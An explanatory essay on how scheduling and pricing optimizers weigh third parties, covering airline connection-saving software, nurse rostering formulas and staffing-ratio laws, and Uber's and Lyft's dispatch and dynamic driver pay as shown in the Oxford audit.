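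Two other versions of the optimizer help separate the effect of counting passengers from the effect of changing speeds. The first counted missed connections but could not change speeds. On a simple average over the 60 scenarios, it prevented 20% of the disruptions and saved the airline 1.3% without holding any connecting flights. When it could hold them for up to 15 minutes, it prevented 61% and saved 2.9%. The second version could change speeds but did not count missed connections, and it prevented only 6% of the disruptions. In the scenarios with small delays, it raised the punctuality of long-haul flights from 93% to 100% but saved no connections. The airline's passenger-related delay costs more than doubled.

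So a large part of the passengers' trouble in the baseline came from a modelling failure, not a conflict of interest. The formula omitted missed connections, which the airline was paying for, and correcting this helped both sides. The airline's estimate of $1.09 a minute is about $65 an hour, well above the $37.56 that the paper uses for the value of a passenger's time. An optimizer that counted all of the airline's own costs and nothing else would have given passengers' delays considerable weight.

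The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The results come from simulations, and the baseline is a simplified version of what controllers do. Experienced staff may notice a large group of connecting passengers even when their software doesn't flag them. The passenger data came from two weeks in November 2008, so they had to be combined with delays from the summer. One author worked for Jeppesen, which made the flight-planning software used in the experiments. Most of the financial benefit came from days with a delay of over two hours, when the airline saved about 18%. On other days it saved less than 2%, and sometimes nothing.

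### Where the interests do conflict

On days with moderate delays, when the latest flight was between 20 and 50 minutes behind, the airline's costs and its passengers' interests conflict even without the modelling failure. When the optimizer could change speeds but not hold connecting flights, 61% fewer passengers had broken itineraries and the airline's costs fell by 0.35%. When it could also hold flights for up to five minutes, 87% fewer passengers had broken itineraries, but costs fell by only 0.10%. An airline that minimized its own costs would therefore choose not to hold flights, saving another 0.25% while many more passengers missed their connections.

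Giving weight to passengers' losses could change the decision here. The airline would give up a little money but still do slightly better than under the baseline. But longer holds do not always help passengers. When a single flight was an hour late, increasing the limit on holds from 10 to 15 minutes raised passenger-related delay costs because more people on other flights had to wait.

United Airlines' ConnectionSaver, introduced in 2019, deals with this conflict by limiting how much it delays the people already on board. The software identifies departing flights that can wait for late connecting passengers and still reach their destinations on time. It accounts for how long the latecomers need to get between gates and how the wait would affect other flights. Many such holds are possible because schedules include spare time, so a plane that leaves eight minutes late may still arrive on schedule.

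If on-time arrival is a hard constraint, the airline can't hold a flight once the spare time in its schedule runs out, no matter how many connecting passengers would miss it. If waiting for 30 of them would make the flight arrive one minute late, it leaves without them. A weighted formula could hold the flight for the 30 and make everyone on board a minute late. The constraint protects seated passengers from a bad estimate of what their time is worth, but it also rules out some holds that would do far more good than harm.

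The formula leaves out people on the ground because they have no itinerary. When a plane speeds up to save connections, the optimizer includes the price of the extra fuel but not the harm that its emissions do to others. Cook and Tanner left the cost of carbon out of their reference values because it was much smaller than ordinary movements in the fuel price. That is sensible in an estimate of what delay costs an airline, but an optimizer that uses these values also omits carbon. *Flight Delays, Operational Responses, and Their Environmental Cost* (Gualini and Malavolti, 2025) uses European data from 2023 to study how airlines make up lost time in the air and how this affects the environment.

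## How do nurse scheduling systems weigh nurses and patients?

A hospital roster affects two groups of third parties, nurses and patients. It determines which nurses work nights and weekends, and how many are on the ward when a patient needs help. The software that draws up rosters represents each nurse individually, with a contract and a list of requests, but it represents patients only as a required number of nurses. Similarly, airline software that counts only flight delays doesn't account for individual passengers.

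### The competition's formula

Researchers test rostering programs on shared problems so they can compare results. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which a program assigns 30 to 120 nurses to shifts over four or eight weeks. The program has to set each week's roster before it receives the next week's staffing requirements.

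Every roster must satisfy four hard constraints. No nurse works more than one shift a day. Each shift has at least the required number of nurses with each skill. Nurses fill only posts they have the skill for, and nobody works a forbidden sequence of shifts, such as an early shift the day after a late one.

The problem also has seven soft constraints, one of which has two weights:

| Symbol | What the formula counts | Weight |
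|---|---|---|
| *U* | Nurses missing from the optimal number for a shift | 30 |
| *W* | Days by which a run of working days is too long or too short | 30 |
| *S* | Days by which a run of the same type of shift is too long or too short | 15 |
| *F* | Days by which a run of days off is too long or too short | 30 |
| *R* | Refused requests for a shift or day off | 10 |
| *E* | Weekends split for a nurse who should work both days or neither | 30 |
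| *T* | Shifts above or below the nurse's contractual total | 20 |
| *K* | Working weekends above the nurse's contractual maximum | 30 |

Mischek and Musliu (2017), in *Integer programming model extensions for a multi-stage nurse rostering problem*, write the objective function as a weighted sum:

minimize 30*U* + 30*W* + 15*S* + 30*F* + 10*R* + 30*E* + 20*T* + 30*K*.

Most of these terms concern nurses' working hours. In a sample score sheet in the competition rules, a four-week roster receives 1,695 penalty points. Eight missing nurses account for 240 of them and seven refused requests for 70, while nearly all the rest comes from awkward runs of shifts, broken weekends and departures from contracts.

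### Two days off for one post

Filling a single post can upset several people, because a nurse with the right skill may have to leave another shift, which a colleague then has to cover. Suppose both nurses had asked for those shifts off. Refusing both requests adds 20 penalty points and leaving the post empty adds 30, so the optimizer fills the post. If filling it meant refusing three requests, the two options would tie, and if it meant refusing four, the post would stay empty.

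When penalties are combined, a rule meant to protect a nurse's weekend can make her lose all of it. Suppose the only nurse available has asked for Saturday off and has a contract that calls for complete weekends. Calling her in for Saturday alone adds 40 penalty points, 10 for the request and 30 for the split weekend, while leaving the post empty adds 30. But if she also works on Sunday, the weekend is no longer split, and the penalty falls to 10. Extra nurses above the optimal number add no penalty. So unless another limit prevents it, the optimizer calls her in for both days, even if the ward doesn't need her on Sunday.

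The sum also ignores how the burden is shared among nurses. Six refusals add 60 points whether they affect six nurses or just one. Contractual limits on shifts and weekends discourage the most uneven rosters, but the formula has no term for fairness among nurses.

These weights come from a benchmark, not from any hospital's policy. The organizers needed a common scale for ranking programs, so the weights aren't evidence that any ward considers a filled post worth three days off. A hospital that copied them into its own software would adopt that trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

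### Patients as a number of nurses

In the competition, the minimum and optimal numbers of nurses change from week to week, partly because the number of patients does. Nothing else about the patients enters the formula. Take a ward with 24 patients, a minimum of four nurses and an optimum of six:

| Nurses on the shift | Patients per nurse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Not allowed |
| 4 | 6 | 60 |
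| 5 | 4.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 0 |

The system adds a 30-point penalty for losing the sixth nurse and another 30 for losing the fifth, although the second loss adds more to each remaining nurse's workload. The penalties are also the same whether patients are seriously ill or recovering from minor operations, unless someone changes the number of nurses required.

The formula therefore protects patients only to the extent that those numbers reflect their needs. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia, estimated that patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day, while the hospitals had 2.6 available. If a hospital set its optimal number at what it could afford to staff, its rosters could score zero for missing nurses while patients received little more than half the care they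 needed.

Patients in the study whose wards provided more than 90% of the required nursing had a 59% lower risk of dying in the hospital. Nursing may not explain all of this very large difference, because the study compares different patients over the same period, and those on better-staffed wards may have differed in other ways that affected their risk.

### A legal minimum in Queensland

Better evidence comes from the Australian state of Queensland, which set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals on July 1, 2016. Adult medical and surgical wards must average at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night.

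In an optimizer, such a law is a hard constraint. For a ward with *P* patients, the number of nurses on a morning shift must be at least *P*/4. A ward with 28 patients needs seven nurses in the morning and four at night. With a minimum of five and an optimum of seven, the competition's formula would let an optimizer leave two morning posts empty for a penalty of 60 points, which it would do if filling them meant refusing seven requests. The law forbids this, but it sets an average for the ward, so one nurse may still have six patients if another has two.

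McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared the 27 hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but didn't have to meet the ratios. They looked at about 232,000 patients before the law and 257,000 two years after it took effect. Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could have been chance. Readmissions within a week increased in the comparison hospitals but not in those with ratios. Stays became shorter in both groups, but more so where the law applied.

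Staffing also improved, mostly in the hospitals with ratios. Of the 36 hospitals with reliable figures, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law and 21 did afterwards. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 1% to 14%. In *RN4CAST Australia*, a set of slides on the study, Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021) estimate that the hospitals with ratios avoided 145 deaths and 29,222 days of hospital care.

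The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions came to more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. One possible reason the hospitals had not already hired them is that a ward manager with a fixed budget has to pay for another nurse but may never see the savings. This would resemble the airline that left missed connections out of its formula even though it was paying for them.

The study's hospitals were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and its staffing figures come from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the law and 27% afterwards. Queensland's health department, which was responsible for the policy, helped pay for the research. Most earlier studies of ratio laws found no statistically significant improvement in patients' outcomes, although the laws generally increased staffing.

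Unlike most research on rostering software, this project also measured how nurses fared. Before the law, half of the nurses surveyed said they had too few colleagues to get the work done, and nearly a third said they had too few to spot early signs that a patient was getting worse. According to Aiken and colleagues, the shares of nurses reporting burnout and job dissatisfaction each fell by six percentage points after the law. Other changes over those two years may have contributed to both declines, but nurses' odds of burnout were also 7% lower for each reduction of one patient per nurse, which is consistent with staffing having made some of the difference.

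### When a hospital can't meet the minimum

A law that protects patients can make rosters worse for nurses if the hospital doesn't hire. If the 28-patient ward used to have five nurses on each morning and afternoon shift, meeting the ratio takes two more on each. That adds 28 shifts a week, enough work for nearly six full-time nurses. Without those hires, the optimizer can meet the ratio only by refusing requests, splitting weekends and lengthening runs of work. If the shortage is large enough, no roster satisfies all the hard constraints.

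This is the main practical dispute in the United States, where California introduced ratios in 2004 and Oregon finished phasing in its own law in 2026. In Pennsylvania, where a ratio bill passed the state House in 2023 but stalled in the Senate, hospital executives say they can't recruit enough nurses, especially in rural areas. Researchers quoted in Penn LDI's *Pennsylvania Nurses Are Overloaded, Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) answer that nurses quit because of heavy workloads. Medical and surgical nurses in the state have an average of 5.9 patients each, and as many as nine in some hospitals. The researchers estimate that moving toward four would save more than $305 million a year through lower turnover and shorter stays. Critics reply that most staffing studies look at a single point in time and can't rule out other differences between hospitals. The Queensland study helps to meet this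 objection, though it is by some of the same researchers.

A legal staffing minimum protects patients only if hospitals obey it. Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* reports that only 63% of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013. Oregon has fined Oregon Health & Science University more than $1.5 million for staffing violations, the most of any hospital, according to Willamette Week's *OHSU Fined Over $1.5 Million for Oregon Staffing Law Violations* (2026). Many more enforcement notices were pending, and a university spokesperson cited the complexity of the requirements. If a hospital expects to pay less in fines than it saves in wages, it can treat the legal minimum as a soft constraint, with the expected fine as the penalty for violating it.

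The same kind of limit does not suit every service, either. Queensland later tried ratios for six months in two emergency departments, an operating theater, two prison health services and a maternity ward. The Office of the Chief Nurse Officer's *2024 Year in Review* reports that, after an independent evaluation, ratios were recommended only for midwives. For the other services, the state revised its planning guidance instead.

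On the maternity ward, a midwife's workload also depends on who counts as a patient. In a consultation paper, Queensland Health describes a ratio of one midwife to six patients on wards for women who have just given birth, with each baby counted as a separate patient. A midwife can then look after three mothers with one baby each. If the rule counted only mothers, the same ratio would allow six mothers and six babies, and nothing in the rule would make an optimizer treat the two workloads differently.

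### What head nurses said and what they did

The law leaves most of a roster's weights to the hospital, which can ask head nurses to help set them, since they often draw up rosters themselves. *Automatic Constraint Weight Extraction for Nurse Rostering*, by Mihaylov, Smet and Vanden Berghe, describes a Belgian hospital ward where head nurses rated the importance of all 50 constraints on their rosters while learning to use an automatic planner. The head nurses had long experience of making rosters by hand, but they found it difficult to express their priorities as abstract numbers.

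They sorted the constraints into six classes with weights of 1, 200, 500, 750, 1,000 and 1,500. One violation in the top class therefore counted as much as three in the 500 class or 1,500 in the bottom one. Many constraints shared a class, so the planner could not tell which of them mattered more.

The planner produced rosters with low penalties. But head nurses were often happier with a roster after changing it by hand, even though their changes increased the penalty the formula gave it.

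Mihaylov and colleagues examined 36 monthly rosters that the ward's staff had made by hand over three years. These rosters broke some high-weight constraints more often, and by larger amounts, than some low-weight ones. The head nurses may still have stated their priorities correctly, because an important rule can be hard to keep or can conflict with another rule. For one constraint, most violations were slightly below the minimum, but a few were far above the maximum. A single weight for both directions can't capture that difference.

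The researchers then inferred new weights from the manual rosters. They made each constraint's weight proportional to

(number of times the rosters respected it) / (number of times it applied).

A rule the ward kept 90% of the time would thus get one and a half times the weight of a rule it kept 60% of the time. The researchers used a search program to generate 36 rosters with the head nurses' weights and 36 with the inferred weights, then scored all 72 with the head nurses' weights. The rosters from the inferred weights had penalties 20% lower on average than the manual rosters, and kept and broke much the same rules. The rosters from the head nurses' weights also scored well but departed from the ward's usual pattern.

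The 20% figure is weak evidence of quality because it comes from the scale the study had found unreliable. It does show that the software could stay close to the ward's usual practice and still improve on the ward's manual rosters by the head nurses' stated standards. The researchers say an expert would still have to judge whether the inferred weights produce better rosters.

Weights inferred from past practice can also reflect a staff shortage rather than a ward's preferences. Suppose a ward refused 40% of requests for days off because it had no one to cover the shifts. The method would give requests a lower weight than rules the ward found easy to keep, and the software would keep refusing them even after the ward hired more staff. Asking the nurses, or having them compare whole rosters, might avoid this. In the Belgian study, the first set of weights came from head nurses and the second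 from their past decisions. The study compared penalties and patterns of violations, so it can't show whether either set left nurses more rested or patients safer.

### Requests as hard constraints

The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan, which has about 620 beds and 760 nurses, is trying out a rostering system in six of its 19 wards. Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues (2025), in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*, describe how they developed its formula with head nurses. For about a year, they generated a new roster for the obstetrics and gynecology ward every four weeks. The head nurse pointed out what was unacceptable or looked unnatural, and the team revised the formula. Some rules emerged only at this stage, because head nurses had followed them without ever stating them.

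The system treats most requests as hard constraints, whereas the competition penalizes a refusal by only 10 points. The system also ranks the soft constraints instead of adding their penalties together, and the ranking varies by ward. It first minimizes penalties at the top rank, then uses each lower rank in turn to choose among rosters that are still tied, so no number of violations at a lower rank can outweigh a single one at a higher rank.

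Within a rank, the penalty for missing a numerical limit grows with the square of the miss. The penalty is 3 if three nurses each work one night too many, but 9 if one nurse works three too many. Squaring therefore favors sharing the extra nights among nurses, which the competition's formula would not do.

In 60% of the test problems that the team designed to resemble the hospital's own, no roster satisfied every hard constraint. The software can then break hard constraints, but it still gives them priority over all the soft ones. In these tests, staff preferences ranked first, rules about the order of shifts second, and daily staffing third. With that ranking, the software would leave several posts unfilled before refusing one request, while the competition's formula would refuse two requests to fill a single post. Both formulas are workable for the same kind of ward, but they give nearly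 opposite priorities to nurses and patients.

Head nurses at Yamanashi give patients a safeguard beyond the ranking. They can change any shift, keep the parts of the roster they like and have the software rebuild the rest, so they can correct a dangerously understaffed night shift. But they have to notice the problem first, and checking a roster takes a lot of work.

Staff nurses also influenced the formula, though only after using the software. Some asked for fewer exhausting shift patterns and a fairer distribution of night shifts and consecutive days off. In response, the team added a rule that places weekly rest days next to requested leave and another that spreads the workload more evenly. Head nurses reported spending less effort on rosters, and nurses said asking for leave was easier because they no longer worried about making work for the head nurse. These comments are encouraging,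 but they are the paper's only evidence about nurses' experience. Its experiments measure how quickly the software improves a roster and how many shifts it changes to do so.

### Who sets the penalties elsewhere

A scheduling system can put a hospital's own rules ahead of the interests of both nurses and patients. In *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty*, Zhang, Tang and Lau (2025) tested a formula on data from a surgical ward with 60 nurses at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. The formula adds up the cost of staffing and penalties for having too many or too few nurses, refusing requests and assigning unpopular shift patterns. The optimizer can therefore schedule fewer nurses than required when the savings outweigh the penalties. But it must always follow the hospital's policy on regular schedules, which limits how many of the three parts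 of the day (morning, afternoon and night) each nurse may work.

Zhang and colleagues found that slightly relaxing this policy, which the hospital had set as an absolute rule, gave nurses much more flexibility and made their schedules only a little less regular. Running the optimizer alone could not have shown this, because it excluded rosters that broke the rule.

Scheduling software for doctors similarly separates requirements from goals. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes a system that a hospital cardiology department uses every day. Doctors enter their preferences through a web page, and hospital staff set the rules and penalties without needing to understand the mathematics. Each ward has a mandatory minimum number of doctors, typically a low number such as one. A higher, desired minimum is a soft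 constraint, and staff choose the penalty for missing it.

Meier and colleagues note that doctors who quit over poor working conditions are often hard to replace, so a hospital has a self-interested reason to respect their preferences. Doctors state their preferences, but the people who configure the software decide how heavily to penalize a roster that refuses one. The paper measures computing time and roster quality, so it doesn't show whether doctors are less tired or more likely to stay.

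### When nurses take single shifts

A hospital can also fill an empty post through an app that offers nurses one shift at a time, which may spare the regular staff. If the formula includes temporary nurses at a low enough price, the optimizer will assign one to the shift rather than schedule a regular nurse on a requested day off.

But scheduling software can enforce rest only between shifts in its records. Suppose a nurse finishes a night shift at one hospital at 8 a.m. and accepts a shift at another that afternoon. The rosters can satisfy each hospital's rest rules while the nurse gets almost no sleep. Neither optimizer can prevent this unless the app or the hospitals share the nurse's hours.

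The required number of nurses also becomes a poorer measure of care, because a formula that counts nurses and their formal skills gives a temporary nurse who has never seen the ward the same value as someone who has worked there for ten years. Hospitals could correct for this by adding a separate skill level for familiarity with the ward, much as Yamanashi's system can use the nurses' combined skill levels instead of a headcount.

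As with ride-hailing drivers, being free to turn down a bad shift protects a nurse less when many others would take it. The hospital then has little reason to consider the nurse's weekends, runs of night shifts or requests in its roster, because it may never need to hire that nurse again.

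## How do ride-hailing platforms divide costs between the firm and its drivers?

A ride-hailing platform, like an app that fills hospital shifts, offers work to whoever is available, pays the person who takes it and owes the others nothing for waiting. Drivers' earnings therefore depend on how often the platform gives them a trip as well as on their share of the fare.

### Matching drivers with passengers

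*Dispatch* is the software that assigns trips to drivers. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works at Lyft, an American platform that employs most of the paper's authors. Every few seconds, the software lists the passengers in a region who still need a driver and the drivers who are idle. It scores each possible pair on predicted pickup time, trip length, pay, the driver's utilization and other factors. It then chooses offers to maximize the total score of that round's matches. If a driver refuses or doesn't answer within, say, ten or twenty seconds, the passenger goes back on the list.

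Matching a whole round of passengers and drivers at once can take less total pickup time than sending each passenger the nearest car. Suppose Ana is two minutes from the first driver and four from the second, while Ben is three minutes from the first and nine from the second. Sending Ana the first driver leaves Ben with the second, and the two pickups take 11 minutes in total, compared with seven if the drivers are swapped.

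When each request goes to one driver at a time, the paper's version of the problem is

maximize Σ p_rd w_rd x_rd,

where *x* is 1 if the platform offers request *r* to driver *d* and 0 if not, *w* is the score of the pair, and *p* is the probability that the driver accepts. As hard constraints, no driver can receive two offers at once and no request can go to two drivers. Because pay and utilization affect the score, the formula doesn't ignore drivers altogether. But Lyft decides how much these count, and a sum of scores gives the optimizer no reason to share good trips evenly, as some fairness-aware dispatch formulas do.

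### Who pays for waiting?

In Britain, Uber pays drivers for the drive to the pickup and for the trip itself, but not for the time between jobs. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, point out that Uber can therefore make cars easier to get by adding drivers, without increasing its costs.

A hypothetical city of 100 square kilometers shows how the costs and benefits can fall on different people. If idle drivers are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest of *n* idle drivers is about ½√(100/*n*) kilometers. Increasing the number of idle drivers from 25 to 100 cuts this distance from one kilometer to half a kilometer. At 20 kilometers an hour, the average pickup time falls from three minutes to 90 seconds.

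If passengers request 300 trips an hour, the 75 extra drivers save passengers 7.5 hours of waiting and drivers 7.5 hours of driving to pickups, but they also spend 75 hours waiting. The extra waiting is worthwhile overall only if an hour saved is worth at least five times as much as an hour spent idle. The platform doesn't have to make that comparison, because it pays for none of the 75 hours and gains from faster pickups when fewer passengers give up.

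Waiting hurts the platform if it makes drivers leave, but, as with pay cuts, that risk mainly protects drivers with good alternatives. A driver with no better job may keep waiting long after the extra car has stopped helping passengers much.

People other than the firm and its drivers also bear some of the cost. Binns and colleagues note that drivers who circle while they wait add to traffic and pollution, and the platform doesn't pay for either.

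### Offering one trip to several drivers

Better dispatch can reduce waiting for both passengers and drivers. Ekbatani and colleagues studied what would happen if Lyft offered each trip to several drivers at once, so that one refusal didn't restart the search for a driver. The platform can then give the trip to the first driver who accepts, or wait for all the answers and choose the accepting driver with the highest score.

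Suppose a nearby driver has a score of 0.9 and accepts half the time, while one farther away has a score of 0.5 and accepts 80% of the time. Offering the trip only to the nearby driver has an expected score of 0.45. Offering it to both raises this to 0.57 if the trip goes to whoever accepts first, or 0.65 if it goes to the highest-scoring driver who accepts. The chance that nobody accepts falls from 50% to 10%.

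The researchers simulated 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in an American metropolitan area, using Lyft's data and 2,000 random variations in how drivers and trips behaved. Passengers waited an average of about 43 seconds for a match when the platform offered each trip to one driver at a time, and about 39 seconds when it offered the trip to up to three drivers at once and gave it to the first to accept. Offering each trip to several drivers also led to more completed matches and, on average, shorter distances between drivers and their passengers. If the same drivers complete more trips, they spend less unpaid time waiting between them, so the change benefits both the drivers and the platform.

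The simulation can't show how large the drivers' gain would be. Its three main measures are match quality, how long passengers wait for a match and the number of matches. Lyft's real scores exist only for pairs that came up in practice, so the researchers substituted a score based on distance alone, which leaves out pay and utilization. They also assumed that drivers would accept trips as often as before. But drivers who know someone else has the same offer may accept worse-paid trips for fear of losing them, a fear that Binns and colleagues describe among Uber drivers. When only one driver at a time has the offer, a refusal delays the passenger, which gives the platform a reason to make the next offer more attractive, but one refusal matters less when three drivers have the offer.

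### Separate prices for passengers and drivers

When Uber started in Britain, a trip's fare depended on its distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share. This *take rate* was 20% at first and later 25%. At 25%, the driver received £3 of every extra £4 a passenger paid. Unless Uber raised the take rate, it could earn more from a trip only if the driver did too.

Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The company now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either will cancel, and other undisclosed factors. A year later, in a call with investors that Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive described the company's focus as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

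When a platform sets a driver's pay separately from the passenger's fare, an optimizer can raise the platform's income by lowering the driver's share. For example, if a passenger has agreed to pay £20, a driver might have an 80% chance of accepting £12 and a 60% chance of accepting £9. The platform would keep £8 from a trip accepted at £12 and £11 from one accepted at £9. Allowing for refusals, it would make an average of £6.40 per offer at £12 and £6.60 at £9, so an optimizer that counted only the platform's income would offer £9. Under a 25% commission, the driver would have received £15.

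Separate prices can also allow trips that a fixed commission would rule out. If a passenger will pay at most £8 and the driver wants at least £7, a 25% commission leaves only £6 for the driver, so the trip doesn't happen. With separate prices, the platform can pay the driver £7 and keep £1. It may also accept a loss on one trip to keep a passenger. In Binns and colleagues' data, some drivers received more than the passenger had paid.

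### The Oxford audit

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, studied how the change had affected British drivers. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers and helps them use their legal right to a copy of the data companies hold on them. 258 drivers contributed Uber's records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers also helped decide what to measure. In a session with 15 of them, some wanted to know why they seemed to be waiting longer, and others suspected that Uber was keeping more than 25%.

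The audit calculates hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, which an employment tribunal had ruled was working time. The other counts only the hours Uber pays for. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an approximate *utilization rate*, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend on trips or on the way to pickups. The figures below are in real terms, before fuel, insurance and other running costs:

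| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour on trips or driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Utilization rate implied by these figures | 60% | 53% | −12% |

Most of the fall in pay per logged-in hour therefore came from drivers spending more time waiting. If the utilization rate had stayed at 60%, pay would have fallen by about 66 pence an hour instead of £3.14. Uber's way of counting hours hides most of the loss because it leaves out the time when drivers earn nothing. It also hid much of the effect of the pandemic in 2020, when demand collapsed and drivers spent more time looking for work.

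Uber's average take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, stayed at 25% across trips, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. The two can differ because Uber keeps more than half of some fares and very little of others, or even loses money on them. For example, if five trips have take rates of −10%, 25%, 29%, 35% and 46%, the average is 25% and the median is 29%. Only 46% of drivers still received an average of at least 75% of the fare.

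The money Uber keeps can also increase while its average take rate per trip stays steady, because its take rates were higher on expensive trips. If a platform keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that between March 2023 and October 2024, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour of driving after paying the driver but before its other costs. That was 38% more than the £8.47 it had left between January 2020 and February 2022. The paper mentions no adjustment for inflation here, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

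Of the 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If their pay had only been fluctuating at random, about half would have earned less. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and the researchers found no clear difference between them in hours or experience. The drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

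The average for these 114 drivers fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although that one was 14%. The discrepancy may arise because only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 features of a trip, such as its distance and time of day. On their scale, 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

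A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, so some of the failure may come from the models, or from a change Uber made to its records in February 2022, rather than from drivers' experience becoming useless. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so if pay did start to follow a new pattern, drivers could in principle learn it.

### How much the audit can show

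The 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 who work for Uber in Britain. They volunteered through an organization that campaigns against the company's pay practices, so they may have had more problems than most drivers. They were slightly younger than other drivers, with a similar proportion of men and women.

The audit also can't show that dynamic pricing caused the changes, because it has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may all have changed at the same time. Several drivers blamed their longer waits on a wave of recruitment. If they were right, most of the fall in hourly pay might have happened under the old commission too, because Uber can take on more drivers without paying for their waiting time. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing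 leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), states that dynamic pricing led to lower earnings, which is a stronger claim than the paper's own conclusion.

The evidence on take rates is more direct, because variation from trip to trip is part of the new system. But Uber, unlike the audit, subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees when calculating its share. For a trip with a full fare of £20, a £2 passenger discount and £14 paid to the driver, the audit would count £6 as Uber's share, while Uber would count £4. The audit also has no take rates for the year before the change, because of the altered records, so it compares the new rates with the earlier fixed commission.

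Uber rejected the findings, saying in a statement quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) that it did not recognize the figures and that its British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. That total doesn't contradict the audit, which measures hourly pay over an earlier period. If drivers worked 20% more hours for 14% less an hour, their total earnings would still rise by about 3%. Uber also said that drivers receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. Drivers can use this to check Uber's average share, but not its share of any particular fare.

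### Evidence from other places

Newer figures come from a lawsuit that WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026. It sued on behalf of drivers in seven European countries over Uber's automated pay and trip allocation, and had hired the consultancy Oxera to estimate their losses. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract from the summons, two-thirds of the British drivers in Oxera's data lost an average of £5,337 a year in income, and 48% of the Dutch drivers lost an average of €7,508. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that these drivers' real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

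These averages cover only the drivers who lost. If the other third of the British drivers neither gained nor lost, the average loss across the whole group would be about £3,560, and any gains would make it smaller. In the Netherlands, slightly more than half the drivers did not lose. The estimates are preliminary. They come from one side of a court case and use the same kind of data as the Oxford audit, so they do not independently confirm it. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

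In the United States, fares have also risen faster than drivers' pay. Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026), published by a company that collects data on gig work, found that passengers paid nearly 10% more in 2025 and that platform fees per trip rose by over 33%, while drivers' gross pay per trip rose by 3.6%. If fares consisted only of platform fees and drivers' pay, the platforms' share would have grown from about 22% to 26%. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different passengers very different prices for the same trip. Under a fixed commission, a driver would receive a share of whatever extra a passenger paid, but a platform that sets fares and pay separately can keep all of it.

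Chicago publishes data on individual ride-hailing trips but doesn't identify the drivers, so *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) uses a simulation to combine the trips into plausible working days. It finds large shifts since 2018 in pay and in how trips are distributed. It also finds gaps between groups of drivers, which probably come from the matching rules or from regional differences in fares. Because the working days are reconstructed, they can't show what any real driver earned.

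Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since the driverless taxi company Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in Tidmarsh (2026), *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, though Waymo may not be the only reason. Unlike a platform that doesn't pay drivers while they wait for rides, a company that runs its own driverless cars has to pay for them while they are idle, so it has a reason to avoid having too many.

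### What flexible hours are worth

Uber's main defense is that drivers choose when to work, and good evidence shows that they value this. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) used data on drivers' hours and earnings to estimate their *reservation wages*, the lowest pay for which they would work at a given time. These vary from hour to hour. Suppose a driver would work for £8 an hour on a quiet evening but would want £25 for the hour when they pick up a child from school. If driving pays £15 an hour, working only the evening hour leaves the driver £7 better off. A job that required both hours would leave the driver £3 worse off, so the driver would turn it down.

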